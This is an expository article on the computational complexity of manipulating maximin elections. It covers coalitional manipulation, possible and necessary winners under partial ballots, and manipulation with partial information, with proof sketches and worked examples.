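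For a group of two or more suspects, the authority must find a true ranking for each. If the authority also specifies who would have won had the suspects voted honestly, the problem is NP-complete under maximin. Dey and colleagues proved this by a reduction from coalitional manipulation, which is NP-complete for two or more manipulators. Under Borda, an authority can efficiently check a group of suspects of any size, even though manipulation is also NP-complete for two manipulators.

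## Coalitions of two or more voters

A single voter who knows the other ballots can use the greedy algorithm to find out quickly whether she can manipulate maximin. Xia and colleagues proved in 2008 that the problem is NP-complete for a coalition of any fixed size from two upwards, in both the unique-winner and co-winner versions. This holds even when all voters have equal weight and the manipulators know all the other ballots. In the 2009 conference version, they wrote that they had resolved an "enigmatic open question".

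### Turning a path problem into an election

The proof is a reduction from a problem about directed graphs, which are sets of points joined by one-way arrows. Given four points a, x, b and y, the problem is to decide whether there are paths from a to x and from b to y that share no points. Finding either path alone is easy, but one path can block the other, and the combined problem is NP-complete.

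One can first tidy the graph, without changing the answer, so that every point is reachable from a or b, no arrow runs from a to y or from b to x, and no two points have arrows in both directions. The election then has one candidate for each point, plus p, whom the k manipulators want to elect. If an arrow runs from s to t, call s a parent of t. The honest ballots produce these margins:

- p loses to every rival by 4k.
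- a loses to y by 4k, and b loses to x by 4k.
- Each candidate loses to each of its other parents by 2k + 2.
- All remaining pairs draw.

All these margins are even, so some set of ballots produces them. The manipulators can safely rank p first, which raises each of p's margins to −3k. For p to win alone, every rival must then finish with at least one margin below −3k.

A candidate has a margin of −2k − 2 against each of its ordinary parents. If all k manipulators rank the parent above the child, the margin falls to −3k − 2, which is low enough. If even one ranks the child higher, the margin is at least −3k, which is too high. An ordinary parent therefore keeps its child's score low enough only if every manipulator ranks it above the child.

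The margin between a and y starts lower, at −4k. It ends at −3k if all the manipulators rank a above y, and at −3k − 2 or less otherwise. A single ballot with y above a is therefore enough to keep a's score below −3k, and a single ballot with x above b does the same for b. One can picture these two pairs as extra arrows, from y to a and from x to b. Pairs that start tied can't fall below −k, so they can't lower a score that far.

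#### From a successful manipulation to two paths

Suppose the manipulators succeed. We can step back from a to a candidate that keeps a's score low, then to one that keeps that candidate's score low, and so on. There are finitely many candidates, so the steps eventually form a loop.

The loop cannot consist only of ordinary arrows, because every ballot would then rank each candidate in it above the next, all the way round, and a ranking cannot be circular. A loop with exactly one extra arrow is also impossible, because at least one ballot matches the extra arrow as well as all the ordinary ones, so its ranking would also be circular.

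The loop must therefore use both extra arrows, the one from x to b and the one from y to a. Removing them leaves a path from a to x and a path from b to y. These paths share no point because the loop visits each point only once.

#### From two paths to a successful manipulation

If the paths exist, k − 1 manipulators rank p first, then the path from a to x, then the path from b to y. The remaining manipulator swaps the two paths. All k manipulators rank the candidates on neither path at the bottom, each below one of its parents.

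Take two manipulators and a graph with one extra point, w. The arrows run from a to w, from w to x, and from b to y. The manipulators vote p a w x b y and p b y a w x:

| Rival | Kept down by | Margin before | Change from p a w x b y | Change from p b y a w x | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | y | −8 | +1 | −1 | −8 |
| w | a | −6 | −1 | −1 | −8 |
| x | w | −6 | −1 | −1 | −8 |
| b | x | −8 | −1 | +1 | −8 |
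| y | b | −6 | −1 | −1 | −8 |

The worst margin for p is −6, so p wins.

Now suppose that both paths have to go through w, with arrows from a and b to w and from w to x and y. Either a or b must be above w on both ballots. If it is a, then a is also above y on both, because y must be below w on both, and nothing keeps a's score low enough for p to win. If it is b, then b is above x on both ballots for the same reason, and nothing keeps b's score low enough. So the manipulators can't elect p in this case, where the graph has no two separate paths.

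For the co-winner version, Xia and colleagues reduced the special defeats to 4k − 2 and the ordinary ones to 2k. A rival's final margin is then low enough at exactly −3k, and the rest of the argument is the same.

### Why two ballots are harder than one

On any ballot, the rival directly below p has no other rival above it. In the reduction, only a and b can hold this position without at least tying with p, and neither can do so on every ballot. A lone manipulator has just one ballot, so whichever rival she puts second will at least tie with p, and the answer is always no.

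Two manipulators can rank candidate *a* second on one ballot and candidate *b* second on the other. The path problem arises because they must then complete two different rankings that both respect the same ordinary arrows.

If all k manipulators had to cast the same ballot, the problem would be easy again, because they could run the greedy algorithm for one voter and count that voter's ballot k times. This method can miss a manipulation that requires different ballots, as in the example with w. However, simple tactics were enough in the American elections that Durand studied.

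Other rules become hard at different points:

| Rule | One manipulator | Two manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Single transferable vote | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Maximin | Easy | NP-complete |
| Borda | Easy | NP-complete |
| Schulze | Easy | Easy |
| Bucklin | Easy | Easy |

Xia and colleagues also obtained the results for ranked pairs and Bucklin. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) gives the efficient method for that rule, which works for coalitions of any size. Maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze had almost identical rates of manipulability in Durand's data, but they differ greatly in how hard it is to compute a manipulation. A rule's position in this table therefore doesn't indicate how often a coalition could profit by lying.

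### The smallest coalition that works

One can also look for the smallest number of manipulators that could make p the only winner, rather than fixing the number in advance. Under maximin, any larger coalition can also succeed, because an additional member who ranks p first raises p's score by one and each rival's score by at most one. This can fail under Copeland's rule. Zuckerman and colleagues give an example with six voters in which p wins alone, but adding any seventh ballot leaves some rival tied with p or ahead.

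Let g be one more than the number of points by which p trails the leading rival. Each ballot adds at most one point to p's score and can't lower any rival's score, so at least g manipulators are needed.

#### Pairs of opposite ballots

Twice that number of manipulators is always enough. They form pairs in which both members rank p first and list the rivals in opposite orders. Each pair raises p's score by two. It adds one to each rival's count against every other rival and nothing to any rival's count against p, so no rival's score rises by more than one.

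With 2g manipulators, p therefore gains 2g points while the leading rival's score rises by at most g. Since p started g − 1 points behind, it wins by at least one. This method requires no search and uses at most twice the minimum number of voters. Zuckerman and colleagues credit it to Vincent Conitzer. They had already proved the same factor of two for a greedy algorithm in which the manipulators fill in their ballots one after another.

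In the eight-voter election used to illustrate the greedy algorithm, A has 2 points, B and C have 3 each, D has 2, and g is 2. Two manipulators who both vote ABDC succeed, because A rises to 4 points and the other scores stay the same. Two manipulators with opposite ballots fail, because one of them must rank C above D, which gives C a fourth point. Four manipulators always succeed, with 6 points for A and 5 for C.

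#### A better greedy algorithm

*An Algorithm for the Coalitional Manipulation Problem under Maximin* (Zuckerman, Lev and Rosenschein, 2011) improved the factor to 5/3. In its algorithm, the manipulators also vote one after another and rank p first, but they order the rivals more carefully.

Each manipulator first looks for rivals who can't gain a point because p or another candidate already on her ballot is one of their worst opponents, and places the one with the lowest score. If there is no such rival, she looks for a loop of worst opponents containing two neighbours who share the lowest score. She places the neighbour that is one of the other's worst opponents, so that the other can't gain a point. If there is no such loop, she places any rival with the lowest score.

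A coalition can benefit from casting different ballots. Suppose three rivals of its preferred candidate p are tied, and each is the next one's worst opponent in a cycle. Every ballot must give at least one rival a point, but three ballots can each give that point to a different rival. The top score among the rivals then rises by one while p's score rises by three.

Zuckerman, Lev and Rosenschein proved that their algorithm does at least this well in any election where no two rivals are each other's worst opponents. A leading rival can gain a point only if it belongs to a loop of rivals who are all tied. The ballot that gives it the point gives none to two neighbours in some such loop. The next ballot raises the score of at most one of them. On the third ballot, the manipulator can start from a candidate whose score is still low and work back along the loop, so that the leading rival is ranked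 below one of its worst opponents.

So 3g/2 manipulators, rounded up, are enough. Since the smallest coalition has at least g members, the algorithm never needs more than 3/2 times the minimum, rounded up. It also finds a manipulation whenever one voter is enough, which is proved separately.

| Smallest coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most the algorithm may need | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
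| Ratio | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The ratio of 5/3 comes entirely from rounding 4.5 up to 5 when the smallest coalition has three members. In a workshop version with the same title, Zuckerman, Lev and Rosenschein proved the same bound but ignored rounding and gave the ratio as 3/2. The difference between the two ratios disappears for large coalitions.

#### Two rivals who are each other's worst opponents

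Two rivals can be each other's worst opponents only if one of them has at least half the votes in all its pairwise contests. Each ballot adds a point to one of the two in their head-to-head contest. Two ballots can give each rival one point, but a third must give one of them a second point, so the top score may rise faster than the main proof allows.

The 2011 paper states that the factor of 5/3 still holds but omits the proof, which the workshop version sketches. While such a pair exists, the algorithm keeps the rivals' top score as low as any method could. Once the pair is gone, no new one forms, and the main proof applies to the remaining ballots. The factor is better supported when every rival loses at least one contest, because no such pair can exist at the start.

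#### How much better an algorithm could be

Zuckerman, Lev and Rosenschein constructed elections in which the greedy algorithm can be this wasteful. The rivals in these elections form many separate loops of three. A well-coordinated coalition gives one member of each loop a point on its first ballot, which links the loops into one large loop. On each later ballot, only one group of three has to gain, and the groups take turns. The greedy algorithm may instead keep rotating the members within each small loop. In one such election, with 300 honest voters and 730 candidates, 103 manipulators are enough, but the algorithm may need more than 150.

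No efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 3/2 unless P = NP. If two manipulators were enough, such an algorithm would have to return a number smaller than three, and therefore exactly two, so it would solve the NP-complete problem for two manipulators.

This argument concerns only the difference between two manipulators and three. When the smallest coalition has ten members, the same reasoning rules out only a ratio below 11/10. It does not rule out an algorithm that uses at most one manipulator more than necessary, which Zuckerman and colleagues achieved for Borda in 2009.

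### Few candidates and destructive goals

The reduction uses a candidate for every vertex in the graph, so it does not show that manipulation is hard when the number of candidates is fixed. In that case, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time if all votes have equal weight.

Trying every combination of ballots soon becomes slow, however, as the number of candidates grows. All the manipulators rank p first, so only the order of the rivals matters. Ten manipulators have 3,003 combinations with four candidates, about 93 million with five, and about 246 trillion with six. A computer can easily check them all for four or five candidates, but six candidates need a better method.

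For any number of candidates, it is easy to determine whether a coalition can stop a candidate *h* from winning. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, describe a method that considers each other candidate *a* in turn. All the manipulators rank *a* first and *h* last, with the rest in any order. This gives *a* its highest possible score and *h* its lowest, so if *a* doesn't finish ahead of *h*, no other ballots would put it ahead. If no candidate finishes ahead of *h* in these trials, the coalition can't stop *h*. With ten candidates, the method takes nine trial elections.

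The coalition may not like the candidate who wins instead of h. If its members want one particular candidate to win, they face the hard problem again.

### Voters with different weights

Votes may also carry different weights, as in a parliament where each party votes as a bloc. In *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, Menton and Singh (2018) regard the unweighted problem as a purer test of a voting rule, because weights can themselves make manipulation hard. Under maximin, weighted manipulation is NP-complete with as few as four candidates.

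Conitzer and Sandholm proved this by another reduction from PARTITION, the number-splitting problem. For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, the honest votes are:

| Total weight | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 20 | a b c p |
| 20 | b c a p |
| 11 | c a b p |
| 15 | p c a b |

Three manipulators with weights 6, 4 and 2 want to elect p. If they all rank p first, p's score rises from 15 to 27, so every rival must stay at 26 or below. The weakest result for c is already 26, against b, so none of them can rank c above b. The weakest results for a and b are both 20, for a against c and for b against a. The manipulators can therefore add at most 6 to each of these two results.

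Every manipulator must add her full weight to at least one of these two counts. If she ranks a above c, her weight goes to a's count. If she ranks c above a, she also ranks b above a, because she ranks b above c, so her weight goes to b's count. The three manipulators have a total weight of 12, so exactly 6 must go to each count. The voter with weight 6 can vote p a b c while the other two vote p b c a. With weights of 8, 2 and 2, the total can't be split equally, and p can't win alone.

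With three candidates the problem is easy. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang proved in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* that if the manipulators can elect p against two rivals, a and b, they can do so by all casting the same ballot. They therefore need to try only two ballots, p a b and p b a.

If p wins, at least one of the rivals a and b, say a, does no better against p than against b. Otherwise, both would do better against p than against each other. One of them has at least half the total weight in their contest, so it would have more than half against p. That would leave p with less than half against that rival, and p couldn't have won. So ranking a above b on every ballot leaves a's score unchanged and can only lower b's. The threshold for hardness is therefore exactly four candidates.

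The pairing method also works with weights. If a coalition can elect p, a coalition with two copies of each member can elect p by casting pairs of opposite ballots. A destructive coalition can use the same test as before, no matter how its weights are distributed.

### When voters may leave candidates out

The results so far require every manipulator to rank all the candidates. In *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots*, Menon and Larson (2015) let voters rank only their favourites and count the unranked candidates as tied for last. The manipulation problem then becomes easy under maximin for any number of candidates, even with weighted votes.

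The manipulators list only p. This adds their full weight to p's count against every rival and nothing to any rival's counts, so no other ballot can do more for p. If all votes have equal weight, the smallest coalition that can succeed has exactly g members, and the only calculation needed is how far p is behind.

This argument depends on scoring by pairwise counts, and the margins variant can behave differently when ballots are incomplete. In the eight-voter election, suppose one more voter wants A to tie for first place. Under counts, she can achieve this by listing only A, which leaves A, B and C with 3 points each. Under margins, the same ballot leaves A at −3 and C ahead at −2. If she instead casts the full ballot ABDC, she also lowers C's margin against D, and A, B and C all finish at −3. Ranking a rival below its worst opponent therefore still helps under margins, and Menon and Larson's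 shortcut can fail.

Other rules also respond differently to incomplete ballots. Narodytska and Walsh (2014), in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, proved that leaving candidates out creates no new manipulations under the single transferable vote. Under Borda, manipulation becomes easy if a candidate listed alone gets full points and the others get none, but it stays NP-hard under two other common conventions for scoring short ballots.

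Many real voters leave candidates out. Narodytska and Walsh report that in Dublin North in 1992, half of the 43,941 voters ranked four or fewer of the 12 candidates, and only 8.3% ranked them all. Elections to the Tasmanian parliament require voters to rank a minimum number of candidates, partly to prevent some kinds of strategic voting. An organisation that hopes to benefit from the computational hardness of manipulating maximin would have to reject all incomplete ballots, which would exclude the votes of people who have no opinion about minor candidates.

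### Single-peaked electorates

Both hardness proofs rely on majority cycles among the honest voters. In the weighted election above, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. In the path construction, the two paths, when they exist, form a majority cycle with the extra arrows. Such cycles can't arise if the honest voters' preferences are single-peaked, so neither proof applies in that case.

If the manipulators' ballots must also be single-peaked along the same line, the problem is easy. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner and therefore wins under maximin. The manipulators need only rank p first and check whether p becomes the median voter's favourite. The order of the other candidates makes no difference.

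Although the manipulation problem is computationally easy, a coalition cannot gain by lying. Voters who want a winner further to the right already have favourites to the right of the median, so changing their ballots cannot move the median further right.

This protection disappears if the manipulators can submit any ranking. In the 100-voter election used to illustrate burying, all the sincere ballots are single-peaked on a line with B on the left, A in the middle and C on the right. The 45 supporters of B get B elected by voting BCA, which places A, the middle candidate, last. No voter with single-peaked preferences on that line would sincerely hold that ranking, but officials can't reject it unless they know the correct line and are willing to forbid unusual opinions. Conitzer and colleagues similarly object that the designer of a voting rule for restricted preferences can't be sure that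 voters' preferences fit the restriction, and that a voter whose preferences don't fit can't vote truthfully.

Under the single transferable vote, by contrast, Walsh showed that weighted manipulation remains NP-hard in single-peaked electorates, even with three candidates.

### Where the hard elections are

For two manipulators who want p to win alone, the problem is difficult only when p is exactly one point behind the leading rival. They can't succeed if p is further behind, and if p is level or ahead, they can both rank p first and list the other candidates in opposite orders. Even when p is one point behind, four manipulators could elect p without any search.

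More generally, a coalition smaller than g always fails, and a coalition of at least 2g can always succeed. If p is 50 points behind, g is 51, so 50 manipulators are too few and 102 are enough. An algorithm is needed only for coalitions of 51 to 101, and the better greedy algorithm will solve many of those cases.

Zuckerman and colleagues define an algorithm's window of error as the range of coalition sizes for which it may fail. They argue informally that if coalition sizes vary widely, few coalitions will fall inside the window. This argument is more convincing for Borda, where the window is at most one voter wide, than for maximin, where it grows with p's deficit. A coalition inside the window may still find a manipulation quickly, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient algorithm might work for most elections.

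If P ≠ NP, their theorem rules out an efficient method that gives the right answer for every coalition. That would matter most to a group that needed to know for certain whether it could succeed, and less to one that could recruit more members or was willing to try a few plausible plans. The groups most likely to fail to find a winning plan are those barely large enough to win, in elections with many candidates and compulsory full rankings. Experiments could help show how often this would happen in practice, but Zuckerman, Lev and Rosenschein left tests of their algorithm to future work.

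## Who can still win when ballots are partly known

The coalitions discussed so far knew every honest ballot in full, but often nobody has this information. An online poll may ask each participant for only a few comparisons, and a voter with hundreds of options may never finish ranking them. The questions are then which candidates could still win and whether any candidate is already certain to win.

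A partial vote records the known pairwise comparisons from a voter's full ranking, the rest of which is unknown. These comparisons are transitive (if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z) and contain no cycles. A partial vote differs from a short ballot whose omitted candidates count as tied, because missing comparisons in a partial vote are unknown rather than ties. An extension of a partial vote is a full ranking that agrees with all the known comparisons.

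Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang introduced the two main concepts, possible and necessary winners, in 2005. A possible winner wins in at least one extension of the partial votes, and a necessary winner wins in every extension. Each has a unique-winner version and a co-winner version. If every extension has some chance of being correct, a possible winner has a probability of winning above 0, and a necessary winner has a probability of 1.

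### One unfinished ballot

In the eight-voter election used to illustrate the greedy algorithm, a ninth ballot can add at most one point to each candidate's score:

| Candidate | Score from eight ballots | Gains a point if the ninth voter ranks it above |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | C |
| B | 3 | A |
| C | 3 | D |
| D | 2 | B |

Suppose officials know only that the ninth voter ranks B above A. Twelve of the 24 possible rankings agree with this. In all of them, B has 4 points, and A and D have at most 3. C has 4 points if the voter ranks C above D, and 3 otherwise.

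B is therefore a necessary co-winner. It is a possible unique winner but not a necessary one, because C may tie with it. C is a possible co-winner but can't win alone, and A and D can't win at all.

### Checking that a winner is certain

*Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2014) gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a candidate c is a necessary winner under maximin. The algorithm looks for an extension of the partial orders in which some rival w scores at least as high as c. The rival doesn't have to win, because c still fails to win if a third candidate finishes ahead of both.

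Since c's score is its smallest count, it is enough to find one opponent y such that N(c,y) is no higher than w's score. The algorithm tries every choice of w and y, which may be the same candidate, and completes each ballot separately:

1. Put y above c, unless the known comparisons put c above y.
2. Move w as high as the known comparisons and the first step allow.
3. Fill in the rest of the ballot in any order.

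If all of w's counts are then at least N(c,y), c is not certain to win alone. If this never happens for any w and y, c is a necessary unique winner. With ten candidates, there are 81 choices of w and y to try.

The first two steps can conflict. If a voter ranks c above w, putting y above c also puts y above w, so w loses a vote against y and perhaps against others. But each ballot contributes only one vote to each contest, so w loses at most one vote against any opponent, while c loses one against y. Putting y above c therefore never leaves w further behind N(c,y). The same completion is best for w against all its opponents at once, and the algorithm can complete each ballot separately.

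In the nine-voter example, the algorithm shows that B is not certain to win alone by taking C as the rival and A as the opponent. B has 4 votes against A. If C is at the top of the last ballot, C has 7 votes against A, 5 against B and 4 against D, so it ties with B at 4. To show that B could fail even to tie, the co-winner version would need all of the rival's counts to be higher than N(c,y). No choice of rival and opponent meets that condition here, so B is certain of at least a tie.

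### Checking that a candidate can still win

Showing that c can win requires a single extension that keeps every rival's score low enough. This is harder because the comparisons on a ballot depend on one another. Suppose officials know instead that the ninth voter ranks C above B and A above D. For B to win alone, this voter must also rank B above A, to give B a point, and D above C, to keep C from gaining one. Each ranking fits the known comparisons by itself, but together they would form a cycle (B above A, A above D, D above C and C above B), so B can't win alone.

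Xia and Conitzer proved that the possible-winner problem is NP-complete under maximin, in both the unique-winner and co-winner versions. They reduced from the exact cover problem, in which one is given a collection of three-element sets and must decide whether some of them together contain every element exactly once.

Take the elements 1 to 6 and the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {3,4,5}. The election has a candidate for each element, plus c, g and h. Each set produces one partial vote, with g's place missing:

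- 1 2 3 c 4 5 6 h
- 4 5 6 c 1 2 3 h
- 3 4 5 c 1 2 6 h

On each partial ballot, g may go anywhere from first place to just below c. Additional complete ballots, which exist by the lemma on margins, set the starting margins. When g is first on all three partial ballots, c and every element lose to g by 5, and c loses to h by 1. Both g and h have a defeat by 7 that no extension can change, so neither can win. The remaining margins are 1 or −1.

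Moving c above g on a ballot raises c's margin against g by 2. But the three elements of that ballot's set are ranked above c, so they move above g too, and each of their margins against g also rises by 2.

| Partial votes with c above g | c's score | Best rival's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −5 | Tie |
| First | −3 | −3 | Tie |
| First and second | −1 | −3 | c wins |
| First and third | −1 | −1 | Tie |
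| All three | −1 | −1 | Tie |

To win alone, c has to pass g on two ballots without any element passing g twice. This works only with the ballots for {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, the exact cover. With {1,2,3} and {3,4,5}, element 3 passes g twice and ties with c. Three ballots are easy to check by hand, but each additional set doubles the number of combinations.

Coalitional manipulation is a special case of the possible-winner problem, in which the honest ballots are complete and the manipulators' ballots are blank. It is hard even with two manipulators, so finding possible winners is hard too. Xia and Conitzer also proved that finding possible winners stays hard when every ballot is missing at most four comparisons. Destructive manipulation corresponds to showing that a candidate is not a necessary winner, which is easy.

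A candidate is a necessary unique winner exactly when nobody else is a possible co-winner. Under maximin, one can therefore find out quickly whether anyone other than c could still win or tie, even though it may be hard to find out who. Some other rules make both problems hard:

| Rule | Possible winner | Necessary winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | Easy | Easy |
| Maximin, Borda, Bucklin | NP-complete | Easy |
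| Copeland, ranked pairs, single transferable vote | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

The necessary-winner test is easy to compute, so officials who question voters step by step can use it to tell when to stop. The possible-winner problem matters more to a manipulator who sees only parts of the other ballots, although she has to choose her vote before she knows the rest of them.

### Two missing comparisons are enough

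Under maximin, the possible-winner problem is NP-complete when each ballot may lack two comparisons, and easy when each lacks at most one (Dey and Misra, 2016, *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard*).

If each ballot is missing only one comparison, each missing comparison can be settled independently. To test whether a candidate c can still win, one can first settle every missing comparison that involves c in c's favour, which fixes c's score. If c then loses to nobody, it at least ties for first place. Otherwise, c's score is some negative margin s, and c can finish first or tied for first only if every rival x has an opponent y with D(x,y) ≤ s, where D(x,y) is x's margin over y. Since D(y,x) = −D(x,y) and s is negative, the contest between x and y can keep only one of their scores at or below s. Each rival who still needs such a contest must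 therefore be assigned a different one, which standard network-flow methods can do efficiently.

With two missing comparisons, one candidate's position can affect two contests at once. Dey and Misra's proof uses a network of points, each with lines to d others. The points come in groups, and the problem is to choose one point from each group so that no line joins two chosen points. The election has a candidate for each point, line and group, and c can win only under these conditions:

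- Each group's candidate needs one point from the group to pass it on d ballots.
- Each line's candidate needs one of the line's two endpoints to pass it on one ballot.
- Each point can make only d such moves, because every move also takes it past another candidate and so improves its own worst result.

A chosen point uses all d moves on its group, leaving none for its lines. An unchosen point has exactly enough moves for all its lines. If a line joined two chosen points, neither would have a move left to hold down that line's candidate, and c would not win.

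Borda and Bucklin have the same threshold as maximin. Under Copeland's rule, if a draw earns more than 0 but less than 1 point, one missing comparison per ballot is enough to make the problem hard.

These results concern elections with many incomplete ballots. If only ten comparisons are missing in total, there are at most 1,024 extensions, and a computer can check them all. But 1,000 ballots with two missing comparisons each could have too many extensions to list.

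### Shrinking the problem

Like manipulation, the possible-winner problem is easy for any fixed number of candidates when votes have equal weight. Nadja Betzler, Susanne Hemmann and Rolf Niedermeier showed in 2009 that the running time needs to grow faster than polynomially only with the number of candidates, not the number of voters.

Kernelisation is efficient preprocessing that shrinks a problem to an equivalent one, called a kernel, whose size depends only on a chosen quantity, here the number of candidates. A kernel is polynomial if its size grows no faster than a polynomial in that quantity. In *Kernelization Complexity of Possible Winner and Coalitional Manipulation Problems in Voting*, Dey, Misra and Narahari (2015) proved that the possible-winner problem under maximin has no polynomial kernel unless coNP is contained in the complexity class NP/poly, which researchers consider unlikely.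 They also proved that coalitional manipulation under maximin does have a polynomial kernel if the number of manipulators is at most polynomial in the number of candidates.

For coalitional manipulation, the preprocessing works because a few manipulators can't change any margin by much. Suppose five manipulators want to elect c, whose worst margin among the honest voters is −100. They can raise it to −95. A rival's margin of −300 will stay below −95 however they vote, and so would −102, so −102 can replace it. A margin of −20 will stay above −95, and so would −88, so −88 can replace it. Moving all these margins toward zero by the same amount doesn't change how c compares with its rivals. A small set of new ballots with the reduced margins can then replace the honest ones. The number needed is at most proportional to m² times the number of manipulators, however many honest voters there were.

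A table of margins can't replace partial votes in this way, because it doesn't show which missing comparisons belong to the same ballot. The proof turns the set cover problem into an election with one partial vote for each set. Ten elements can form 1,023 different nonempty sets, and each additional element roughly doubles that number, so an election with a modest number of candidates can have a huge number of different ballots. Xia and Conitzer's reduction couldn't have established this, because it uses only three-element sets, whose number grows no faster than the cube of the number of elements.

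Dey and colleagues conclude that finding possible winners is significantly harder than coalitional manipulation, even though both problems are NP-complete. Their result means that preprocessing is not guaranteed to reduce every instance to a small kernel, but it could still simplify many real elections.

### Candidates who join after the vote

Ballots may also be incomplete because new candidates appear after people have voted, as can happen in a long-running online poll. Each ballot then ranks all the original candidates, but each newcomer could go anywhere in that ranking.

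Suppose that four voters prefer A to B and three prefer B to A, and then Z joins. B can still win if the full rankings turn out to be:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | Z A B |
| 2 | A B Z |
| 3 | B Z A |

B scores 3, while A and Z score 2 each. A newcomer can't raise an original candidate's maximin score, so Z can help B only by beating A by enough to lower A's score. Z's own score must also stay low enough for B to win.

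Xia, Lang and Monnot (2011), in *Possible Winners When New Alternatives Join*, proved that deciding whether an original candidate can still be a co-winner is NP-complete under maximin, even when the number of newcomers is fixed. *New Candidates Welcome!* (2011) reports that the problem is easy under plurality, Borda and veto for any fixed number of newcomers. The general possible-winner problem is NP-complete under both maximin and Borda, but Borda becomes easy when the ballots are missing only the newcomers' positions.

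### Uncertain party nominations

*Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) studies elections in which the voters' full rankings are known but the nominees are not. Each party will nominate one of its potential candidates, and the problem is to decide whether some combination of nominations would let a given party's nominee win. Under maximin, deciding this is NP-complete even with four voters and at most two potential candidates per party.

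In the four-voter construction, the party's candidate p draws 2 to 2 with every other nominee, so its score is always 2. It wins alone only if each rival nominee loses to another rival, and the difficulty lies in choosing rivals that meet this condition. Adding two voters with opposite rankings leaves the outcome unchanged, so this construction and a separate one with five voters extend the result to every larger fixed number of voters.

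*Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for checking whether a nominee p would win under maximin no matter whom the other parties chose. Its running time is at most proportional to m²(m + n), where m is the number of potential candidates. Like Xia and Conitzer's method, it tries each possible rival together with an opponent that could determine p's score. It then searches the remaining parties one at a time for nominees who would leave the rival strong enough to stop p. Under ranked pairs, the same question is computationally hard even when the number of voters is fixed.

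## Computing a manipulation from partly known ballots

A manipulator who has seen only parts of the other ballots must cast a single ballot without knowing the missing comparisons, so a ballot that works in one extension of those partial ballots may fail in another.

### Four goals in one election

Six voters have cast the ballots DCBA, DBAC, DACB, CBAD, BACD and ACBD. A seventh voter ranks D last, but nobody else knows how she orders A, B and C. The eighth voter is the manipulator, and her sincere ranking is DABC.

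If she puts D first, D gets 4 votes against every rival, and every rival gets 4 against D. The rivals' scores then depend on how the last two voters order A, B and C. From the first six ballots, A has 2 votes against B, B has 2 against C, and C has 2 against A. Each of these counts rises by one for each of the last two voters who ranks the first candidate of the pair higher. A rival therefore ties with D if both voters help it in this way, and otherwise finishes behind D. If ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet, D has to win alone, and the winners are:

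| Seventh voter's order | DABC (sincere) | DACB | DCBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | A | D |
| ACB | A | A | D |
| BAC | B | D | D |
| BCA | B | D | C |
| CAB | A | A | C |
| CBA | D | D | C |

*Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) defines a dominating manipulation as an insincere ballot that never gives the voter a worse outcome than her sincere one and sometimes gives her a better one. DACB is a dominating manipulation here, because whenever it changes the winner, it does so from B to D, her favourite. DCBA is not, because it sometimes elects C, her least favourite, when the sincere ballot would elect someone else.

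Dey, Misra and Narahari (2018), in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting*, define three other goals. Theirs leave out the voter's full preferences and concern a single candidate c, who must win alone:

- Weak manipulation makes c win in at least one extension.
- Opportunistic manipulation makes c win in every viable extension, meaning every extension in which some choice of ballot would make c win.
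- Strong manipulation makes c win in every extension.

Weak manipulation is possible for D, and every extension is viable. If the manipulator knew the seventh voter's order of A, B and C, she could reverse it so that their two ballots disagreed on every pair of these rivals. But no single ballot works for all six possible orders. Her ballot must rank A above B, B above C or C above A, since avoiding all three would create a cycle, and the seventh voter may have ranked that pair the same way. Neither opportunistic nor strong manipulation is therefore possible.

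If she wants A to win alone, the seventh voter must rank A above B. Otherwise, A gets at most 3 votes against B, which is no more than D's score. The three orders with A above B are therefore the only viable extensions, and the ballot ACBD makes A win in all of them. This is an opportunistic manipulation but not a strong one.

Now suppose she learns that the seventh voter ranks A first. Only the top two rows of the table remain possible. Voting DCBA elects D in both, so that ballot is a strong manipulation.

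If a candidate can't win in any extension, every ballot counts as an opportunistic manipulation, because there are no viable extensions to satisfy.

### What is hard under maximin

With full information, one voter can solve all four problems using the greedy algorithm. With partial votes, the results are:

| Goal | One manipulator | Two or more manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Dominating | NP-hard | Not studied in the 2011 paper |
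| Weak | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Opportunistic | coNP-hard | coNP-hard if their number is part of the input |
| Strong | Easy | NP-hard |

Some of this hardness comes from coalitional manipulation, which is NP-complete under maximin for coalitions of two or more voters. A complete ballot is a partial vote with only one extension, so when all the known ballots are complete, weak and strong manipulation are both the ordinary coalition problem. Strong manipulation by a coalition is also in NP under maximin, because the efficient test for a necessary winner can check any proposed set of ballots, so it is NP-complete.

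Dey and colleagues say that opportunistic manipulation inherits its hardness in the same way, but this doesn't follow from their definition. When all the other ballots are complete, the answer is always yes, because if the coalition can elect c, the ballots that do so qualify, and if it can't, any ballots qualify. Finding such ballots is still hard, because counting the votes would then show whether the coalition can elect c, which would solve the coalition problem.

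#### A partner becomes an unknown voter

Weak manipulation is hard even for a lone manipulator, because the two-manipulator problem reduces to it. Suppose two manipulators want to elect c, and one is replaced by a voter about whom the other knows only that she ranks c first. The remaining manipulator can succeed in some extension exactly when the pair could have succeeded together, because the rest of the new voter's ballot can match what the replaced manipulator would have cast.

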